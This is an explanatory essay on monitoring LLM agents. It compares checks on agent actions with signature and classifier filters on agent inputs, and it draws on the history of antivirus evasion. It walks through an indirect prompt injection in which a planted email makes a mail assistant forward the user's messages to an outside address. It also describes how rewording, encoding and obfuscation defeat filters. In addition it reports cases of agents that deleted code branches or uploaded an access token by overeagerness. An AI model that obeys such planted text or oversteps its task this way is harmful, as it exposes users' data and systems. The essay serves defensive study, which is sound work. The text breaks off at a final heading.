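# Monitoring LLM agents by what they do, compared with signature detection on what they read

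## What does it mean to monitor an agent's inputs or its outputs?

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM), which takes in and produces text, carry out tasks by calling tools such as a mail account, a browser, a command shell or a payment service. These tools act on real accounts and files, so an agent that goes wrong can lose data or send money, where a chatbot would only have given a bad answer. Developers therefore add checks. Some search the text that reaches the agent for signs of an attack, while others examine what the agent does in response. Antivirus engineers faced a similar choice between recognising a malicious file and watching what a program does once it runs, and some of the vocabulary for agents comes from them.

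### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one accepts, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model calls the tool "shell", giving it the folder to work in and a command that prints the file README.md. The software runs the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can then use the file's contents to choose the next call. A turn can take hundreds of calls, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another call.

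The model can act on a file only by writing text that names a tool. Ordinary software then carries out the call, and a check can run before it does.

The loop is also vulnerable because the result of a call enters the same stream of text as the user's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) traces the problem to LLMs having no formal way to tell instructions from data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes it as an inverted ranking. An agent should obey its developer first, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and the environment last, but most implementations treat text from the environment as if it had authority. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in something the agent will read, to make it pursue the attacker's goal. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres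 et al., 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the instructions arrive through a web page, file or email rather than from the person typing. It compared processing such text to running arbitrary code.

### An inbox with one bad email

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarise the unread messages. The assistant calls a tool that returns the text of twelve emails. One of them, from a stranger, tells any assistant reading it to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address before doing anything else. If the assistant ignores this instruction, it only writes the summary. If it obeys, it searches the mailbox, sends what it finds to that address, and then writes a good summary, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. In the second case, the injection has succeeded and the session has been hijacked.

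Greshake and colleagues described an attack of this kind in 2023. AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues' test environment, gives agents mail, banking, travel and Slack tools and plants instructions in the data they read. In one example, the attacker's goal is to leak the victim's emails. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an agent that uses a web browser, describes a milder case. An email in a Gmail inbox was addressed to the agent by name and contained an instruction to take a survey. The agent mistook the email for one from its user, but asked whether to go ahead.

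### The trace and the detector

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write the record of a session, its trace, as a sequence of steps:

τ = (s_1, …, s_m), with s_t = (a_t, u_t, o_t)

Here a_t is the tool the agent called at step t, u_t the arguments it gave, and o_t the result that came back. The hijacked inbox session has three steps:

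- s_1 = (read inbox; unread only; the text of twelve emails)
- s_2 = (search mail; last thirty days; forty messages)
- s_3 = (send mail; the outside address and the forty messages; "sent")

The planted instruction is in o_1, and the evidence that the agent obeyed it is in the tools and arguments of steps 2 and 3. An input check looks for the attack in the user's request and the results o_t, while an output check on actions looks for the attack's consequences in a_t and u_t.

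The bare triple omits the user's request, which an output check usually needs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives an example of a harmless AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team lead, so a send call is correct. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that blocks calls outside known legitimate behaviour. Its trace begins with the user's prompt and records whether each argument's value came from the prompt, a trusted result or an untrusted one. In s_3, this record would show that the outside address came from the body of a stranger's email.

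A detector assigns a score f(τ) to a trace τ and flags the trace when f(τ) ≥ θ, where θ is a chosen threshold. Lowering θ catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. A detector can also score a single email or pending action in the same way, instead of a whole trace.

A detector's recall is the share of real attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks. Prevalence is the share of all sessions that are attacked, and when it falls, precision falls too, even if the detector stays the same. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

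OpenAI's report on Operator, for example, describes a monitor that watched the screens the agent was reading and paused the agent when it suspected an injection. The monitor missed one of 77 injection attempts, a recall of 99%, and OpenAI put its precision on that test set at 90%. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, a false-positive rate of about 0.34%. That rate is per screen, and a session may include a hundred screens. If errors were independent, which they probably aren't, a harmless session of that length would have a 29% chance of at least one needless pause. Published figures use rates per screen, per action and per session, which are different quantities.

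### Where a check can sit

There are five natural places for a check, and the inbox session looks different from each.

| Place | What the check reads | What it meets in the inbox session | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user's prompt | A harmless request for a summary | Before the agent starts |
| Tool results | The text of the emails | The planted instruction | Before or as the model reads it |
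| Proposed action | The request, earlier steps and the pending call | Forty messages about to go to an address the user never mentioned | Before the call runs |
| Finished trace | Every step, with results | The full sequence of read, search and send | After the mail has gone |
| Effects on systems | Sent mail, changed files, new processes, network connections | Outgoing mail that a summary does not require | As the effect occurs, or later |

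A single product may use several of these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that lets the company's programming agent work without asking permission for each step, with one layer monitoring what the agent reads and another monitoring what it does. The first scans tool results and, if it finds something that resembles a hijacking attempt, attaches a warning before the agent reads them. The second, a separate model, judges each risky action before it runs. Anthropic gives this model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the tool results. In the inbox case, it would never receive the stranger's email, so the email could not mislead it. However, it also cannot tell whether an argument in a tool call came from a legitimate result or whether the agent made it up.

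Checks on effects need not rely on the agent's own record. In AgentDojo's experiments, ordinary code inspects the state of the mailbox or bank account after the run to determine whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to an LLM judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) mentions AgentSentinel, which guards a live agent with an LLM auditor that checks sensitive tool calls against the task and against traces from the underlying system.

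The last column of the table separates checks that can block from checks that can only report. A blocking check at step t has access to the steps up to t−1 and the pending pair (a_t, u_t), but not to o_t or anything the agent does afterwards, and it must return a decision while the agent waits. Many blocking checks use only part of the information available to them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives as typical rules a ceiling on payments, a list of permitted tools for the task, and a requirement to ask the user before deleting anything. Each inspects the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session. Such a rule can stop s_3 if it forbids mail to unknown addresses, but it cannot express that the agent first read a stranger's email and only then looked for messages to send.

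An audit of the finished trace can use the whole sequence, but by then the attacker already has the forty messages. Abbasi and colleagues state that recall in their experiments counts hijacked sessions found afterwards, not actions prevented. I think this is easy to overlook when comparing figures, even though a blocker with 90% recall protects the mailbox owner much more than an audit with the same recall.

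A false alarm also takes up an analyst's time in an audit, but interrupts the agent's work when the monitor can block actions. Anthropic reduces this interruption by telling the agent why an action was refused, so that it can try a safer route, and stops the session only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. *Efficient Auditing* proposes limiting cost by using a fixed rule to select which pending actions to hold and sending only those to an LLM auditor, which can block them.

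### Three sources of harm

The stranger's email is only one way a mail assistant can do damage. OpenAI's report on Operator sorts the risks by which party is at fault, and the same categories apply to agents in general. The website (or email) may be hostile, the user may ask for something harmful, or the model may do something the user did not want.

A malicious user might tell the assistant to email everyone in the address book while posing as their bank. No third party has planted instructions in this case, and researchers test it separately with benchmarks such as AgentHarm. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentHarm as a set of openly malicious multi-step tasks, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. A check on the request has a fair chance of catching this user, because the request may state the harmful intent plainly. An output check that tests only whether each action serves the user's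 request will miss the fraud, because every email does serve it. To catch this user, an output check has to compare actions with a policy that forbids certain actions no matter who requests them.

In the remaining case, nobody attacks the agent. The user asks for a summary, and the assistant finds the inbox cluttered and deletes three hundred old messages. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 ordinary tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance, five of them severe or hard to undo, including an email to the wrong recipient. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic divides such cases into overeager agents that try to help but take more initiative than the user would approve,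 honest mistakes about what an action will affect, and models that pursue a goal of their own. It attributes both incidents to overeagerness. None of these categories requires hostile text, so an input check that searches for attacks has nothing to find in any of them, but the deletion or upload appears in the tool call.

### What "output" and "signature" cover

People use both "input" and "output" loosely, so they can agree or disagree by accident. An agent's output may mean its final message, its actions, their effects, or its reasoning where the developer can read it. Output-based monitoring covers all four. Bolin points out that a programming agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine, not its closing message. In the hijacked inbox session, the final message is a faithful summary, so a filter that checked only that message would pass it. Anthropic's action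 check deliberately ignores the agent's reasoning so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check. Anthropic regards monitoring the reasoning as complementary, because it may reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless, while the action check can stop a harmful act even when the model has concealed its motive. Engineers also call what a tool returns "tool output", although it is input to the model.

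Strictly, a signature is a fixed string or pattern taken from known attacks, and an input signature is one that a filter searches for in incoming text. People also use the word loosely for any detector that inspects incoming text, including an input classifier, which is a trained model that scores text as attack or harmless without needing an exact match. Signatures and classifiers deserve separate names because a classifier can, at least in principle, recognise wording that was not in its training data. LlamaFirewall, a set of guards from Meta, contains both an input classifier and a monitor of actions.

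In the recorded AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues studied, five fixed strings occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the harmless ones. A strict signature rule that searched for those strings reached an AUROC of 0.998. The strings also occurred in 94.7% of the traces where the attack failed, so the rule is useful for detecting attempts but barely indicates whether the agent obeyed. It scores so well because the benchmark's attacks reuse the same few phrases, which real attackers have no reason to do.

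## What happened to signature detection in malware?

Antivirus engineers in the 1980s benefited from repetitive attacks, as the five-string rule does in AgentDojo. Early viruses copied themselves byte for byte into each program they infected, so anyone who knew a few of a virus's bytes could find all its copies. Virus writers soon made the copies harder to find.

### Matching bytes

*Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how signature detection originally worked. A researcher who received a new virus looked for a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to it and present in every file it had infected. The researcher added this sequence, called the virus's signature, to a list, and the antivirus program searched each executable file on the disk for every signature on the list.

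Searching for signatures took little computation once engineers noticed where viruses sit in a file. Almost all viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes, and most attached to the beginning or end of a program, so a scanner could catch the great majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Later scanners followed a program's first instruction to wherever it jumped and searched only there, because a virus that takes control at the start is certain to run.

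Signature matching also produced few false alarms, because the chosen bytes rarely appeared in legitimate programs. Each signature belonged to one virus, so a match identified the virus by name, which helps in removing it.

Signature detection was fragile, though. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes a virus that puts the line 1234567 at the top of each file it infects, so that it can skip files it has already infected. A scanner can refuse to run any file that begins with that line. If the attacker changes the line to 123456, the scanner misses every new copy until someone updates the scanner. *Analysing Compiled Binaries Using Logic* (Moreira Hamasaki, 2018) also points out that malicious code has to infect at least one computer before an analyst can extract a signature from it.

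### Viruses that changed their bytes

Virus writers first turned to encryption. An encrypted virus stores its body in scrambled form, usually with a new key for each infection, next to a short routine that unscrambles the body when the program runs. The routine stays the same in every file, and most routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, so scanners searched for those. Because signatures this short sometimes matched harmless programs, engineers added a second test, in which the scanner tried to undo the encryption and looked for the virus in the result.

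In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote 1260, the first known polymorphic virus. He started from an older virus, Vienna, whose disassembled code Ralf Burger had published, then added encryption and randomised the decryption routine. Each new infection by a polymorphic virus carries a newly generated decryption routine that does the same job with different instructions, much as 3 + 1 and 6 − 2 give the same result. According to Nachenberg, the more complex generators could produce billions of billions of billions of different routines.

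Antivirus companies at first responded by writing detectors by hand for individual viruses. These detectors looked for the kinds of instruction sequence that a known generator produced. They took a trained analyst a lot of work to write, slowed the scanner down, and tended to mistake legitimate code for a decryption routine.

By the mid-1990s several companies had added emulation to their scanners. The scanner loads a suspect file into a simulated computer and runs it there safely. A polymorphic virus then decrypts its own body, and the scanner pauses at intervals to search the simulated memory for ordinary signatures. This works because the decrypted body is the same in every infection. Emulation cut the time researchers needed to add a new polymorphic virus to the list from days or months to minutes or hours. This form of emulation still relied on signatures, since it ran the program only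 to expose code for the scanner to search, although it is sometimes described as the beginning of behavioural detection.

Emulation also required a time limit, because most files are clean and the scanner has to stop checking each one at some point. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes per program would expose almost every polymorphic virus but make the product too slow for the average user. A virus writer could exploit the limit by padding the decryption routine with instructions that did nothing, or could write for an older processor that the emulator did not imitate correctly.

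Metamorphic viruses went further and rewrote their whole body, so there might be no constant block of code to find, even in memory. In *Detecting Undetectable Computer Viruses*, Venkatachalam (2010) built a generator of viruses that provably evade any signature, and popular commercial scanners missed them. A trained hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, easily detected the same viruses by examining their code. Similarly, trained input classifiers may detect malicious prompts that input signatures miss.

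Alongside emulation, engineers developed heuristics, rules about suspicious traits that many viruses share. The first such tools appeared in 1987, and the F-PROT scanner had a fairly modern version by 1991. One early rule flagged programs that jumped to the end of the file before returning to their normal starting point, which is typical of viruses but unusual in other software. A rule like this can detect a virus that no analyst has seen, but it can't identify which virus it is.

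The growing number of malware samples also put pressure on signature detection. The testing institute AV-TEST had 333,425 samples in its database in 2005 and counted almost 5.5 million new ones in 2007. That year Symantec sold Norton AntiBot, which watched running programs for the behaviour of bots, malware that puts a computer under someone else's control. Symantec's SONAR technology brought the same approach into the main Norton products. Both judged a program by what it did on the machine, so neither needed a signature for it.

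### What the proofs establish

Theorists meanwhile asked whether a perfect detector could exist at all. Cohen's proof that it cannot is short. Suppose someone offers a procedure D that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. Now write a program p that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies:

if D(p) then exit, else spread

If D returns "true", p exits and is harmless. If D returns "false", p infects other files. D is therefore wrong about p, and the same construction works against every candidate for D.

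Cohen argued that detection by behaviour has the same limit. A virus uses services that other programs also use, such as writing to files, so a behavioural detector has to distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. His example is a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. It meets his definition of a virus, and certain inputs trigger the infection. Judging its behaviour perfectly would therefore require judging those inputs perfectly, which the first proof rules out. The result gives no theoretical reason to prefer watching a program to inspecting it.

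Imperfect detectors are still possible. Cohen observed that some scheme can detect any particular virus, though no scheme can detect them all. He suggested accepting some false alarms and missed viruses, and raising an alarm when events that are rare in normal use pass a threshold. He also foresaw that an attacker who knew the threshold could keep the rate of infection below it.

Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, strengthened the theorem by changing the order of its quantifiers:

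- Cohen: for every detector A, there is a virus V that A does not detect without error.
- Chess and White: there is a virus V that no detector A detects without error.

A virus can contain a subroutine that it replaces with a random program each time it spreads. For any proposed detector, one possible descendant has that detector as its subroutine. This descendant runs the detector on itself, exits if the result is "true", and spreads otherwise, so the detector misclassifies it either way. Even an analyst who fully understands a sample of a virus therefore cannot always write an error-free test for that virus.

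Chess and White thought the practical effect was small. The programs that defeat a detector in these proofs are artificial, and no user would complain if a scanner wrongly flagged one. They suggested that users want a scanner that finds every viable copy of a virus and wrongly flags almost none of the harmless programs people actually have on their computers, which is possible under both theorems. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly concludes that when a problem is impossible in theory, we should redefine the goal and look for methods that work well in practice.

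*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a more practical limit. Static analysis means examining a program without running it. By 2007, researchers had built static tools that looked for meaningful patterns, such as code that finds its own file and copies it elsewhere, instead of exact bytes. To recognize these patterns, a tool has to work out which functions the program calls and where it keeps its data, and both depend on constants in the code. Moser and colleagues replaced these constants with calculations that always give the right number but hide it from static tools.

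In the strongest version, the calculation contains a logical formula in the form

(V₁₁ ∨ V₁₂ ∨ V₁₃) ∧ … ∧ (Vₙ₁ ∨ Vₙ₂ ∨ Vₙ₃)

where each V is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The program picks random values for the variables and computes 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 if they do not. The obfuscator chooses a formula that no values satisfy, so the result is always 0. A static tool that wants to determine this exactly has to establish that the formula has no solution, and deciding whether such formulas have solutions is the problem called 3SAT, which is NP-hard: nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case. Running the program gives the value almost immediately, on average after checking fewer than seven clauses.

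They then disguised three worms that four commercial scanners had all recognised. Two of the scanners now missed all three. The other two still caught two of the three, but only because their signatures included bytes from the worms' data, which the disguise did not change. An advanced static tool that searched for self-copying code also missed all three. The simpler disguise increased program size by an average of 237% and made processor-heavy programs run about 50% slower, which a worm's author would probably accept.

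Moser and colleagues' NP-hardness result applies to exact answers in the worst case, so a good solver or an approximation may still succeed on a given program. A scanner could also treat obfuscation itself as suspicious, though legitimate companies obfuscate code to protect their intellectual property. Moser and colleagues concluded that running the program is a necessary complement to static detection.

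### A profile of normal behaviour

A monitor that watches running programs needs a standard to judge them by. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed recording what a program normally does and flagging departures, without needing a description of any attack. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. Their idea came from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones.

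Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, illustrate the method with a small example. During normal use, a program makes these seven calls, where "mmap" maps a file into memory:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

A window three calls wide slides along the record one call at a time. It produces five sequences. The last repeats the first, so the profile has four entries: (open, read, mmap), (read, mmap, mmap), (mmap, mmap, open) and (mmap, open, read). Later the program runs again, and the sixth call is mmap instead of read. The monitor compares each window of the new record with the profile.

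| Window in the new record | In the profile? | Positions that differ from the nearest entry |
|---|---|---|
| open, read, mmap | Yes | 0 |
| read, mmap, mmap | Yes | 0 |
| mmap, mmap, open | Yes | 0 |
| mmap, open, mmap | No | 1 |
| open, mmap, mmap | No | 1 |

Two of the five windows, or 40%, are new. That percentage depends on the length of the record, which is awkward for a server that runs for months. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore preferred to take the largest value in the last column and divide it by the window length, which gives 1/3 here. They proposed setting the alarm threshold on this measure of difference.

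For the real tests, they used windows of ten calls. They sent 112 artificial messages through sendmail, a Unix mail program, and recorded more than 1.5 million calls. The resulting profile held only 1,318 distinct sequences, although its 53 different calls could form about 10¹⁷. The method had a chance of working because normal behaviour used so few of the possible sequences.

The researchers tested five successful intrusions against sendmail, a printing program and a file-transfer server, and all five departed from the profile. In most, the most unusual window differed from the closest normal window in five to seven of ten positions, but in the least anomalous runs of one intrusion it differed in only two. The method also detected failed break-ins, as well as forwarding loops in sendmail, which are errors rather than attacks. These tests could not measure false alarms, because the researchers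 had defined everything in their synthetic record as normal.

The method ignores the arguments of the calls, so opening a harmless file and opening a confidential one look the same. In the hijacked inbox session, it would miss the outside address, the only detail that reveals the attacker. The profile can also be wrong if someone is already attacking the system while the engineers are recording what is normal.

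### What watching cost, and why signatures stayed

False alarms were the main drawback of looser detection, whether it judged code or behaviour. A malware analyst writing for the antivirus company G DATA (2022) recalls an approach designed for zero false positives that detected only 37.8% of malware files. The target was so strict because the Windows folder on a Windows 10 machine contains roughly 500,000 files, so a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce about 500 false alarms on every clean machine. Intrusion detection has the same problem with false alarms because real attacks are rare.

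Adding more detectors does not solve this. Hofmeyr and colleagues point out that if an intruder has to pass n independent layers, each of which misses with probability q, the chance of passing them all is qⁿ. If each layer raises false alarms at rate r, the expected number is n × r. Three layers that each miss 20% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless events would together miss 0.8% of attacks, but produce about three false alarms per hundred harmless events. Real layers are rarely independent, so the reduction in misses is usually smaller than the formula suggests.

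Emulation also makes the user wait before a program starts. A monitor on the live machine avoids that wait, but the program has already acted by the time the monitor has enough evidence, and the user may have to undo damage. Some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects signs that an analyst is watching.

Signature scanning has none of these delays, and it can stop a known virus before it runs. Even when another defence detects a virus, the user generally wants to know which one it was, and a signature can identify it. So vendors kept signature scanning and added the newer methods to it. In 2010, twenty years after the 1260 virus, Venkatachalam wrote that most antivirus systems still relied primarily on signatures.

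### Is a malicious prompt a kind of malware?

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has developed into a class of malware, and that defenders should treat it as one. They call it promptware: text, images or audio that cause a model to carry out malicious activity with the permissions of the application around it. Their model of an attack has seven stages, which attackers may skip or combine:

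1. Initial access, when the planted instructions reach the model.
2. Privilege escalation, when a jailbreak gets past the model's safety training.
3. Reconnaissance of the tools and data available to the application.
4. Persistence in its memory or in documents it will read again.
5. Command and control, when it fetches fresh orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement to other users, devices or programs.
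7. The attacker's final objective, such as theft of data.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents. In the abstract they report at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages, but in the introduction they report at least 15, so the exact number is uncertain. Their shorter essay of the same name, on Schneier on Security, describes an attack that began in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the planted text led it to open Zoom and stream video of the victim. In another demonstration, an email made a mail assistant copy the malicious text into new messages, which infected the recipients' assistants. This self-copying is close to Cohen's original idea of a virus. Neither demonstration included reconnaissance or command and control.

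Building on the malware framing, Schneier on Security advises defenders to assume that hostile text will get in, and to interrupt the stages that follow. Several of those stages are actions the agent takes, such as writing to memory or contacting other people, so an output-based monitor can look for them without recognising the wording of the hostile text.

Attackers can also hide prompts much as the encrypted viruses of the 1980s and 1990s hid their code. They can put a prompt into Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, or draw its words with keyboard characters. A filter can sometimes undo these tricks before searching. Paraphrased instructions are probably more like metamorphic viruses. Emulation worked against polymorphic viruses because every copy eventually unpacked the same body, but a paraphrased instruction has no such body to unpack.

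But the comparison weakens when defenders run a suspicious input to see what it does. A machine instruction has a fixed meaning on a given processor, while the effect of a prompt depends on the model, the surrounding text, and often chance. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge this difference, listing the outcome of prompt injection as non-deterministic and the outcomes of three older kinds of code injection as deterministic. Suppose a planted email hijacks an agent in 10% of runs, which is enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails. A single sandbox test would miss the attack 90% of the time, and ten independent tests would all miss it about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A test agent with different tools or a different user request might never react at all.

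The impossibility proofs don't carry over directly either. They require a program that can run the detector on itself, with no fixed limit on what it may compute. A model that reads a given text and writes a reply of limited length always stops, so with its random choices fixed, running it would show what it will write. It is harder to foresee every context in which an agent might read the text, and to decide whether the user wanted the resulting action. An agent with a command shell can also write and run arbitrary programs, and Cohen's theorem applies in full to those programs.

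Schneier on Security seems to overstate the contrast between LLMs and traditional computers when it says that traditional computers strictly separate code from data. Cohen wrote in 1987 that there is no fundamental distinction between the two, because the same information can serve as either, and Brodt and colleagues give the missing separation as the root cause of older injection attacks too. The difference is that a programmer can pass a value to a database in a way that prevents it from being treated as a command, while developers have no equally firm way to mark an email as data for an LLM.

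The analogy is also weak on the behavioural side, because an agent that takes on whatever its user asks behaves more like a user than like a system program. Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled system programs instead of people because a program like sendmail has one limited job and does it in much the same way from month to month, while users do many different things and change their habits. A single profile of an agent's normal sequences would either be broad enough to miss many attacks or flag legitimate work that the agent had not been given before.

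## How do input filters recognise an attack, and why does rewording defeat fixed patterns?

An input filter judges text instead of actions, so it doesn't need a profile of an agent's normal behaviour. Filters differ mainly in how far they generalise beyond the attacks their developers have collected, and the methods that generalise further usually cost more to run.

### Fixed strings and regular expressions

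The simplest input signature is a fixed phrase. A regular expression is a more flexible pattern that can allow alternatives, gaps and optional words. For example, the pattern "ignore … instructions" matches those two words with something between them. In both cases, the rest of the text does not affect the match.

Pattern matching takes little enough computing power to run on billions of pages. Google's threat intelligence teams used patterns of this kind, including "if you are an AI", to look for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Most matches from a naive search were harmless, such as research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used pattern matching only as a first pass. It then used its language model Gemini to classify each suspicious passage by its intent and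 by whether it fitted the surrounding document, and people reviewed the results.

The remaining injections were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, and Google considered these unsophisticated. That finding partly reflects the method, because a search for known phrases mainly finds injections that use them, and Google acknowledges that it may miss uncommon phrases. Google also repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, an increase that the search method doesn't explain as easily.

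Fixed patterns are also easy to write and explain. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source set of guards. Any developer who can write a regular expression can add a scanner to the set, which is useful when a particular attack phrase is already circulating.

### How many ways there are to ask

The stranger in the inbox example, who wants the user's mail forwarded, has a choice of wording in at least six places: the verb, the word for the messages, the period they cover, the phrase that introduces the address, the phrase that puts this task first, and the reason for it. Five alternatives in each place give

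5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5⁶ = 15,625

wordings that all ask for the same thing. A list of exact sentences from a hundred known attacks would cover at most 0.64% of them.

A regular expression needs only thirty entries to cover all 15,625 wordings, because it can list the five alternatives for each of the six parts separately. But a writer who has one more alternative for each part can produce 6⁶ = 46,656 wordings, and the pattern matches only about a third of them, because a single unlisted word is enough to avoid a match. The pattern also assumes a fixed order, while a writer can rearrange the parts, spread them over several sentences or use another language.

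No list of whole sentences can be complete, because a writer can add a harmless clause to any sentence on it and get a new sentence that asks for the same thing. The number of possible attacks is technically finite, since an agent can only read a limited amount of text at once, but it is very large. A text with twenty places where the wording can vary, and five alternatives for each, has about 95 trillion versions.

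This argument does not rule out a short list of loose patterns, because a pattern with gaps can match any number of sentences. But loose patterns cause false alarms. A pattern that flagged every text containing both "forward" and "mail" would catch many versions of the stranger's instruction, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary office correspondence.

### Tests for unusual text

Some automatically generated attacks contain strings of characters that no person would write. A filter can look for these without a list of known attacks by measuring how predictable the text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

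perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish scores much higher, and the filter flags text above a threshold. The cost is one pass of a language model, possibly a small one, over everything the agent reads.

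A perplexity filter can miss a few strange tokens if it averages over a long text. Suppose an email has 980 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/20 each and 20 strange ones with a probability of 1/50,000 each. The perplexity of the whole email is only about 23, which is hardly suspicious, although the 20 strange tokens have a perplexity of 50,000 when scored alone. The filter therefore has to score short stretches of text separately, but it will then also flag product codes, log files and encoded attachments, which agents often have good reason to read.

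The test is no help against the stranger's email. That email is in fluent English, and so are all 15,625 versions of its instruction.

### Trained classifiers: Prompt Guard 2

Prompt Guard 2, the input classifier in LlamaFirewall, reads user prompts and tool results. Chennabasappa and colleagues built it from DeBERTa models, which are small language models for classifying text. The larger version has 86 million parameters and covers several languages, while the smaller has 22 million and works best in English.

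In outline, a classifier of this type turns a text x into a vector h(x), a list of numbers that represents its content, and computes

p(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h(x) + b))

Training adjusts w, b and the network behind h(x) until p is close to 1 for the attacks in the training set and close to 0 for the harmless texts. The resulting classifier can catch many of the reworded attacks that a fixed pattern misses. A language model trained on a large amount of text gives "ignore" and "disregard" similar vectors, because people use the two words in similar contexts. A reworded attack can therefore have a vector close to those of known attacks even if it shares no phrase with them.

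The harmless training examples for Prompt Guard 2 came from web content, user prompts and ordinary instructions to language models. The attack examples came from curated collections, synthetic data, and tests in which Meta's staff attacked earlier versions. Chennabasappa and colleagues also penalised overconfident predictions on harmless prompts during training. They changed how the model splits text into tokens so that inserted spaces would be less likely to hide a phrase.

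Meta built the first Prompt Guard to detect any text that might divert an agent from its goal. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. Meta narrowed the second version to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, assigning it a role without safety rules, or imitating the special formatting of its internal prompts. These attacks are repetitive, which makes them easier for a classifier to learn.

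Meta tested the classifiers on a private collection of prompts, drawn from different datasets than the training examples and machine-translated into eight more languages.

| Classifier | AUROC, English | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, English | AUROC, multilingual | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.980 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
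| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

The times are for an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The first version has a slightly higher English AUROC than the 86M model, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, it catches about a fifth of the attacks, while the 86M model catches nearly all of them. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that flag too much harmless text to be usable.

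The classifier is less effective on agents. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of ten models and counted a hijack as prevented if the classifier flagged any message in the trace. The 86M model cut attack success from 17.6% to 7.5% while barely reducing completed tasks, so about four in ten of the successful attacks still got through. It probably missed these because it targets explicit jailbreak phrasing, and an instruction planted in a tool result can hijack an agent without any. The five fixed strings that Abbasi and colleagues identified would probably catch more of these hijacks, since a signature can beat a trained classifier when the defender already has the exact attack.

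An independent comparison had similar results. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on InjecAgent, a benchmark whose "enhanced" attacks add a stock phrase demanding that the agent ignore its previous instructions. PromptGuard cut the success rate of the basic attacks from 24% to 13%, and of the enhanced attacks from 28% to 2%. PIGuard, another trained classifier, cut the rates to 15% and 3%. Both were much better at catching the stock phrase than the harmful request.

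A trained classifier depends on its training examples. It can recognise new phrasings of the kinds of attack it was trained on, but it may have learned the style of those attacks instead of what makes them harmful. Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on a second.

Different thresholds and versions also make published figures hard to compare. In Wang and colleagues' AgentDojo test, PromptGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 40%, whereas Meta reported a drop of less than one percentage point for Prompt Guard 2. Wang and colleagues' results table gives no version number, so their figure may be for the first version, which raised many false alarms.

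### Asking a language model

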